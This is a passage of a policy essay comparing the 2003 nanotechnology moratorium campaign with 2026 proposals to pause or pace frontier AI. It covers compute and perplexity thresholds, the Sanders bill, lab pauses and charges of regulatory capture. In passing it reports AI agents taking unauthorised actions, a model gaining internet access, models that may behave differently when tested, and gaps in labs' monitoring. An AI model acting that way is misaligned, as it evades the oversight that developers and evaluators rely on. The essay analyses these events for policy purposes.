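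The obvious definition was by size, from 1 to 100 nanometres, but that range included many products already in use. Tyre makers have mixed carbon black, a kind of soot, into rubber since the 1910s, and its grains are usually a few tens of nanometres across. Doxil, a cancer drug on sale in the United States since 1995, carries its active ingredient in fatty bubbles just under 100 nanometres wide. By 2003 ordinary computer chips had transistor parts shorter than 100 nanometres. A moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, read literally, would have covered carbon black and Doxil, and a moratorium on all nanotechnology would have covered the chips too.

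The ETC Group's own term, Atomtechnology, was even broader. Semiconductor Digest gave its definition as a range of techniques "involving the manipulations of molecules, atoms and subatomic particles to produce materials", which describes most of chemistry. The group described the danger in terms of the whole field, but its demands covered only parts of it.

There was still a respectable argument for defining the moratorium by particle size. Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist at the University of Liverpool, reviewed the evidence for the ETC Group's April report and found that particles generally become more toxic as they get smaller, and that their material seems to matter less, though he added that much research remained to be done. If he was right, the makers of carbon black had no good reason to expect an exemption. Reynolds wanted regulators instead to judge a nanomaterial by its characteristics,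 regardless of how it was made. This would have spared harmless materials, but it required toxicity tests that hardly existed. The ETC Group itself called the three recent studies of nanotubes inadequate and inconclusive.

There was also no standard method for measuring particle size. This matters because a real powder contains grains of many sizes. Suppose a powder has 1,000 grains of 20 nanometres for every grain of 200 nanometres. The large grain is ten times as wide, so it weighs 10³ = 1,000 times as much as a small one. The small grains are nanoparticles, and they make up 99.9% of the powder by number but only half of it by weight. A rule for powders made "mainly" of nanoparticles would therefore cover this one if the inspector went by number, but not if the inspector went by weight.

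### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not say how to measure power. It might have meant parameter count, training compute or test scores, which do not always rank models in the same order. OpenAI had published neither the parameter count nor the compute for GPT-4, so other companies could not have compared their models with it on either measure. Brookings asked who would do the measuring, and whether anyone could write a size limit without leaving loopholes.

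The letter asked laboratories not to train such systems, but nobody can test a system until it is at least partly trained. A developer who judged a system's power by its test scores would therefore also have had to predict those scores.

None of this would have mattered much if the laboratories had wanted to pause. Few companies could train a model of that class in 2023, and they knew which of their projects the letter was about. A company that restrains itself hardly needs a definition, because it knows its own projects. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) A precise definition becomes necessary when a government has to impose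 a pause on companies that don't want one.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the obvious candidate for a precise rule. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model in the earlier example, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below that threshold, but training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put it above. The rule covers very little unrelated work, since hardly anyone trains a neural network with 10²⁵ operations except to build a large AI model.

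The weakness of the rule is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that compute does not track every risk, and that better algorithms could sharply reduce the amount an advanced model needs. Developers find cleaner data, better network designs and better training settings, and each lets them reach the same ability with less arithmetic. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* every year, then after *t* years

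compute needed = (compute needed at the start) / *r*ᵗ.

The table applies this to an ability that at first takes 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Years later | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Compute needed, falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would stop covering that ability almost at once. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it for about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

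Nobody knows the exact rate. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the threefold column is close to their central estimate and the sixfold column is slightly beyond the fast end. They used models released up to 2023 and measured performance by how well the models predicted text, which leaves out improvements from later stages of training. The rate may have risen since. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at METR, which tests AI models, who wrote in November 2026, without giving a figure, that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

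A government can respond by lowering the threshold every year, which keeps the dangerous models inside the rule but brings in others. If the threshold has to fall threefold each year, it drops from 10²⁵ operations to 3.7 × 10²³ within three years. OpenAI used about that much in 2020 to train GPT-3 (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.2 × 10²³). Many more companies can afford a run of that size, and most of them would not be using the best methods, so their models would fall far short of the ability that worried the legislators. The nanometre definition caught too much from the beginning, whereas a compute threshold catches almost nothing irrelevant at first but more each time the government lowers it.

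A more basic objection, made in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, assumes that ever larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. Developers now get much of the improvement from training done after pretraining and from letting a finished model work longer on each question. A law can count the later training toward a model's total training compute, but it is harder to see how it could count the work the model will do for customers after its release.

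The Institute for Law & AI would keep the threshold but use it as a filter, so that a large run leads to closer examination rather than an automatic ban. Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes his plan, under which outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those grounds.

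A definition can be crude if it only decides which models to test. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer has to spend time and money on tests, whereas under a moratorium the developer could not build it at all. The same reasoning suggests that the ETC Group had a better definition than its critics allowed, but attached it to the wrong demand. A range of 1 to 100 nanometres was far too wide for deciding what to forbid, but it would have worked quite well for deciding which powders to test for toxicity.

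### Rules based on capability

By November 2026 Amodei was discussing limits on the pace of AI as well as tests before release. UA.News reports that he saw two ways to write such limits into law. One caps the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. The other bars them from training or deploying models above a certain capability level without suitable safeguards. He prefers the capability rule and would let a government agency set the levels. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting and policy group, likewise defines pacing as controlling when developers build "AIs above a specified capability level".

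A capability rule has two advantages over a compute cap. It does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient, because a model that can break into a bank's computers is equally dangerous however much compute was used to train it. It also gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards, since better safeguards allow them to proceed, while a compute cap treats careful and careless companies alike.

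But someone has to find out what a model can do. Regulators could require tests at intervals during training, which would solve part of the timing problem in the 2023 letter, but the tests could still miss some abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the abilities that emerge from pretraining as hard to predict, and he expects future models to be better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, because the models had reached the top of the scale.

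Amodei's more detailed proposals raise the same problems of definition. Under one of them, a company could not use a "significantly more powerful" new model, in UA.News's words, to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. An inspector can count the days, but an agency would have to decide what "significantly" means, much as readers of the 2023 letter had to decide what "more powerful" meant. Anthropic has promised not to use each new model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, though it may use the model for safety work. Some research serves both purposes. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, helps make a model both safer and more capable.

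### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI has suggested a measure between compute and capability. Perplexity records how well a model predicts the next fragment, or token, of a text it has not seen before. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

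In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that OpenAI's models acquired transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems in quick succession. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past it until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

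A week or so later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They accept that applying any shared standard will take some judgment.

Perplexity does solve the erosion problem. If a better method lets a developer reach 0.80 with a sixth of the compute, the model still scores 0.80 and the limit still applies. This is why the METR employee thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Developers also track perplexity throughout pretraining, so they would know when they were getting close to the limit.

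Pachocki concedes, however, that the figures are hard to compare across laboratories, which train on different mixtures of data and evaluate on different texts. Zvi adds that they also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, so that the log-probabilities of its tokens add up to −200 for both. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 200/250 = 0.80 and 200/200 = 1.00. Only the first would appear to have reached the level at which OpenAI saw transformative abilities. Laboratories could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would still need a common text. OpenAI reports its scores on its own internal code, which its competitors presumably cannot see.

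Pachocki also admits that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, which is a more serious weakness for a pause. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, differ little on OpenAI's graph. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may hide some improvement. Even so, if the laboratories had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could probably still have built most of what OpenAI released up to late 2025.

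No model can predict text perfectly, so there is also a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. If the floor were 0.60, a move from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the error that could still be removed. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove a fifth. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so equal improvements in score would not mean equal increases in danger. He also writes that it was far from clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts, although each company could check its own figures against it.

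### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses both kinds of definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress.

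According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The ban on fine-tuning closes part of the gap that counting only pretraining compute would leave.

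The permanent ban has to define superintelligence by what a system can do, and the sponsors' own documents do this in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". That category is much narrower, and The Standard describes the bill's definition in similar terms. Like the ETC Group's release of April 2003, the sponsors' documents leave a company unsure what it would have to stop.

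The narrower wording still leaves open whether a system must outperform an average person or the best expert, and AI could reach those two standards years apart. Somebody would also have to list the domains that "most domains" refers to. The bill also covers any system with the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. That is the harm people fear, but no laboratory can test for it directly. Evaluators can test for parts of it, such as whether a model copies itself to other computers or breaks through security, but they then have to judge how close those parts together come to the full ability.

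Vagueness is a bigger problem when people can go to prison. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions would face up to 20 years, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The compute threshold would probably survive such a challenge, since an engineer can calculate whether a planned run would exceed it. The definition of superintelligence might be struck down, at least until the new department turned it into a list of tests.

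A temporary pause on AI therefore avoids the definition problem that nanotechnology had, but a permanent ban largely does not. A pause of a year or two can be defined by a fixed compute threshold, because methods will not improve enough in that time to make the threshold meaningless. The threshold would stop some harmless models and miss a few dangerous ones, but companies would know what they had to do, which was never true of the moratorium the ETC Group proposed. A permanent ban would have to track the danger itself as methods change, so regulators would need reliable tests of what a model can do. In 2026, their supply of such tests was not much better than toxicologists' supply of nanoparticle studies in 2003.

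## Whether it matters who asks

Nobody who asked for a nanotechnology moratorium could have carried one out. Bill Joy and the ETC Group ran no nanotechnology laboratories and made no powders, so they had to persuade the people who did, or a government that could compel them. In AI, some of the people now asking for a slower pace run the companies that train the models. They can slow their own work, and in 2026 they did so several times, for a few weeks each time. But they also sell the models, which gives critics a reason to distrust the rules they propose.

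### The nanotechnology campaigners

In early 2003 the ETC Group had seven employees in Winnipeg, North Carolina, Mexico City and Oxford. The Taipei Times put its annual budget at roughly $525,000, most of it from donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation. The American nanotechnology programme had about 1,350 times as much to spend. Pat Mooney, the group's director, had dropped out of high school and had no research credentials in nanotechnology. He had become known in the 1990s for opposing Monsanto and other chemical companies over genetically modified crops with sterile seeds.

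That reputation got his papers attention, but it also made them easy to dismiss. Mike Roco, the head of the American programme, called the ETC Group "nonscientific" and "a group that fights against technology". People who had followed the group more closely were kinder. Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Institute, the field's main discussion forum, called Mooney sincere and smart. Kevin Ausman ran operations at a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, whose researchers had supplied the findings that prompted the first moratorium call. He credited the ETC Group with being the first outside science to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials. But he was dismayed that it also warned of "green goo", engineered microbes that multiply out of control, which he considered science fiction.

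In April 2003 the ETC Group appealed directly to scientists to back the moratorium. No scientific society or leading nanotechnology researcher appears to have done so. The group was, after all, asking researchers to stop their own laboratory work. Vyvyan Howard, the Liverpool toxicologist, reviewed the evidence for the group, but that was not in itself an endorsement of the moratorium. Mooney may not have expected much support. When Peterson questioned his strategy, he told her, "It gets people's attention."

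Joy had much higher standing as a technologist, but he had earned it in computing. He depended on physicists to judge whether molecular manufacturing would work, and they disagreed. Neither he nor most of his readers could settle the disagreement from their own research.

Prince Charles was the most famous person to raise concerns. In spring 2003, newspapers reported that he was worried about grey goo. In ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*, Jim Thomas of the group's British office said that the prince had ordered several copies of *The Big Down* but had not spoken to the group. Only four of the 80 pages in *The Big Down* deal with molecular manufacturing. Thomas thought it reasonable to assume that the prince also knew about the other issues it covers, such as the health effects of nanoparticles and possible job losses.

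In July 2004, the prince wrote in the Independent on Sunday that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would one day devour the planet. He asked who would bear the risks of the new techniques and who would be liable if they went wrong, but he did not ask for a moratorium. Thomas's guess was therefore much more accurate than the headlines. The prince's fame had put nanotechnology on front pages, but alongside the fear that was easiest to mock. According to ETC Group, industry and some scientists replied that his concerns were non-existent, centuries away or fit for pulp fiction, without addressing the powders in sunscreen.

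### The biologists who stopped their own work

Molecular biologists had shown 30 years earlier that a request from inside a field could pause research. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter in Science about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. Berg had already postponed one of his own, which would have put genes from a tumour virus into a gut bacterium. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied, although no law required it. In February 1975, after the pause had lasted about seven months, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules graded by risk.

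The biologists had advantages beyond their expertise. They asked for little, and their readers were colleagues who depended on the same few public funders. Hardly any money was at stake, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Critics still complained that the scientists had written their own rules and kept wider ethical questions off the agenda.

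### AI insiders join the calls

The AI letter of March 2023 had far better scientific backing than the ETC Group had. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and in May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company. Mooney's lack of credentials may have hurt his cause, but the AI letter did not get any laboratory to pause even with signatories like Bengio.

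Anthropic had made its own conditional promise to stop training any model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, Semafor reported. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". By June the company was saying the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

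On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory and several senior people at Google. The signatories warned that automated AI research could make AI too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

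The employees' open letter asks for preparation to slow AI down later, not for a slowdown now, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He considered the wording masterful because people could sign even if they thought the time to slow had not come. No leading company had endorsed the 2023 letter, which asked for an immediate stop, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this more modest request within hours. OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

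Some of the employees wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped companies would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, according to UA.News. Coxon had seen the work from inside and no longer earned a salary from it, but by resigning he also gave up any say he had over what Anthropic trained.

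Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared soon afterwards, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk had also said development should slow. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Rivals who agree among themselves to slow a product down may be breaking antitrust law.

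### What the companies paused

OpenAI acted first, slowing the development of Astra, its next flagship model, in August because the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had done this before. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.) The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face.

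OpenAI acknowledged that it had not halted all research, and smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. When that run restarted, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

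Around the beginning of September, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused some work after its agents took unauthorised actions. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of such models and, briefly, its own tests.

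OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

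The incidents seem to have contributed more to these pauses than the employees' letter did, though some people in the industry credited the letter. OpenAI had begun restricting its models immediately after the Hugging Face attack, which it disclosed a week before the letter came out. A commentator known as Roon, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, asked the companies to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" next time.

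Anthropic's delay in November came closer to that. Amodei put off pretraining the company's next model from November to January and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was meanwhile moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

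He called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that pace, even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks of the year, the company would still have made 46 × 2 = 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. Smaller research runs continued, so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

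OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, while the 2023 letter had asked for at least six months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whose non-profit had supported the employees' letter, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### The charge of regulatory capture

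Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A leading company may welcome regulation if it hurts competitors more. If compulsory audits cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on audits, and one with $100 million would spend 20%.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that suited it. The usual way to protect small companies is to exempt those below a certain revenue. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. A start-up that hopes to grow past the limit, for instance, would have to prepare for the rules anyway.

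The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate over AI rules is happening in public, before voters who are wary of the industry. That reply became weaker in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reports that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

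In his November essay, Amodei took positions that a company seeking regulatory capture would probably avoid. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wrote that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and liability. But he published them after the leak, so the criticism may have influenced them.

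The design of a speed limit also affects who gains from it. Suppose the leading company's capability is 100 on some scale and its rival's is 90. If the law forbids anyone to go above 100, the rival can catch up while the leader waits. If it allows each company to gain two points a month, the leader stays ten points ahead while the law lasts. Amodei prefers to block models above a given level until their safeguards are good enough, which resembles the first rule. That could hurt a leader badly, though a rich company may also meet the safeguard requirement sooner. In September he also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can quote that as an admission of commercial motive, but it also explains why a company might agree to be slowed.

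Sacks's charge resembles Roco's complaint about the ETC Group. A warning is weak evidence of danger if the person giving it would have done so even without any danger, whether out of hostility to technology or for profit. That is a reason to check the warning rather than reject it, since Mooney's lack of credentials had no bearing on whether nanotubes could damage lungs, and Anthropic's profits have no bearing on whether its models can be controlled.

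Actions that hurt a company are better evidence of what it believes than statements are, because a company that didn't believe its own warning would have less reason to take them. It is hard to judge how much the delay harmed Anthropic. The company gave up at least six weeks in a close race, but its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked the caution or been reacting to something else.

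### Whether the industry should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and media at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that good intentions give way to commercial ones. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares in Anthropic, which went public two months later. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in February gives this view some support.

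Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would come from people with a stake in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He would rather see existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

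Karpf overstates how far Amodei trusts the industry. Even in the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. In November he proposed compulsory testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block dangerous models, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Zvi quotes with approval.

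Karpf's practical worries have held up better. By December, Zvi writes, the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators were still of some use. METR published the awkward finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast while its chief executive called for a slower pace, and it helped find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. It is hard to say whether METR would remain as frank in a worse dispute, with no law guaranteeing its access.

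### Asking for less than a halt

Critics of the employees' letter also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop by itself, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone merely falls behind. The pauses of 2026 show that this is only partly right, since two rivals each stopped some training without any agreement and remained at the frontier. But those pauses were short, and each company kept enough work going to limit its losses, so they provide little evidence about whether a company could stop alone for a year.

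Events in 2026 also give critics reason to doubt that insiders would ever ask for a long pause. The Next Web recounts that, in about six months, Anthropic warned of a danger to civilisation, weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model anyway and filed to sell shares.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but that would not be a reason to reject a pause that included them. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and suspects that he would not. If Zvi is right, the leading insiders want a different policy, and a treaty alone would not bring them to support a full halt. A campaign for one would then have to succeed against their opposition, as the ETC Group's would have had to.

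The biologists of 1974 gave up a few experiments for several months and had almost nothing to sell, so their example does not settle whether insiders can be persuaded to support a pause. The AI companies have shown that they will accept a loss of about that size, but a ban on superintelligence would require them to give up the product that some of them were founded to build.

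## Whether the harm must already be visible

The nanotechnology campaigners warned that self-replicating machines might one day consume the environment, and that the powders already in sunscreens might be damaging people's health. Nobody had built such machines, but by 2003 there was some animal evidence that the powders were harmful. In March 2023 the people who wanted to pause AI were also warning mostly about machines that did not exist yet. Since July 2026 they have been able to point to real attacks by AI agents.

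### Grey goo and damaged lungs

The evidence that nanoparticles were harmful came from studies of laboratory animals and from an argument that their large surface made them reactive. Howard, the toxicologist who reviewed the evidence for the ETC Group, thought this reactivity was the most likely reason the particles were toxic, but said that nobody had fully established the cause.

None of this showed that a sunscreen or a tennis racquet had made anyone ill. Toxicologists distinguish hazard, the capacity to do harm, from risk, which also depends on how much of a substance reaches people and by what route. Researchers often put particles straight into an animal's windpipe, but consumers aren't exposed that way, and nanotubes embedded in a racquet are very unlikely to get into anyone's lungs. Workers who handled the loose powder had more reason to worry, but there were few studies from which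 to estimate their risk.

For *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, Phillips (2003) interviewed Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University. She dismissed self-replicating machines because no laboratory had demonstrated one, but she accepted that the ETC Group had valid concerns about how nanomaterials might affect people and ecosystems. She wanted about 10% of nanotechnology spending to go to toxicology, which was getting almost nothing. The United States had earmarked £484 million for research grants that year, so 10% would have been about £48 million. Her Rice colleague Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, saw no need for special vigilance. He said that industry had introduced many new materials over the past century and that nobody was advising people to eat nanomaterials.

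The press was more interested in the machines than in the powders. The headline on Phillips's article called the critics a "grey-goo gang", although the ETC Group had set grey goo aside. The article also described Bill Joy as imagining "hordes of mutant nanoparticles", which confuses the powders with the machines. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, had come out the previous November, and Prince Charles's supposed fear of grey goo reached the front pages that spring. A scientist could truthfully reply that no such machine existed and never mention the mice. The ETC Group complained about such replies, but it was partly to blame. It had told journalists that the real threat was green goo, though Colvin saw no better evidence for that than for grey goo, and it had covered molecular manufacturing and the powders in the same report.

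In June 2004 Drexler, who had first described the danger, withdrew much of the warning. He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. A factory about as mobile as a desktop printer, with its nanoscale parts fixed inside, would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of assemblers. It could make the parts for a second factory, so output could still double repeatedly, but it could not move around and consume its surroundings. Nobody would then have a reason to do the difficult engineering needed to build a runaway replicator. Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that grey goo had become an "obsolete distraction", and that researchers had begun to discard small replicators more than ten years earlier. Joy had therefore based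 part of his case in 2000 on a design that specialists were already abandoning.

Drexler had an interest in saying so, because fear of grey goo had led other scientists to disown his ideas. But he still wrote that runaway replication was physically possible, and that the main danger was what people would choose to do with molecular manufacturing in a world of economic and military competition. Someone who wanted to halt the technology could have used that argument, whereas a moratorium based only on grey goo would have lost its justification within a few years.

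### The dispute over present harms

The open letter of March 2023 asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). It cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that all four distanced themselves from the letter within days.

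They replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded. They thought the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and distracted people from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, committing "massive data theft", spreading synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make developers disclose their training data and model designs and answer for their products' output. They agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for ways to tell synthetic media from real and its view that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

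The ETC Group had made nearly the same complaint in 2002 about people who studied future machines and neglected the products on sale. But it wanted to halt new products of that kind, so its remedy addressed the harm it had complained about. A pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on the market, and the working conditions and synthetic media that Gebru and her colleagues objected to would have remained. They had good reason to think a pause would do little about those harms, whether or not the future danger was real.

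The critics' argument was weaker when they treated that danger as a fantasy. Grey goo became less plausible as engineers worked out better designs, whereas loss of control over AI became more plausible as developers built systems that could carry out long tasks by themselves. In 2023 the critics could fairly say that existing models were nowhere near taking over anything, but they could infer little from this about what the next few generations would do.

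### The agent attacks of 2026

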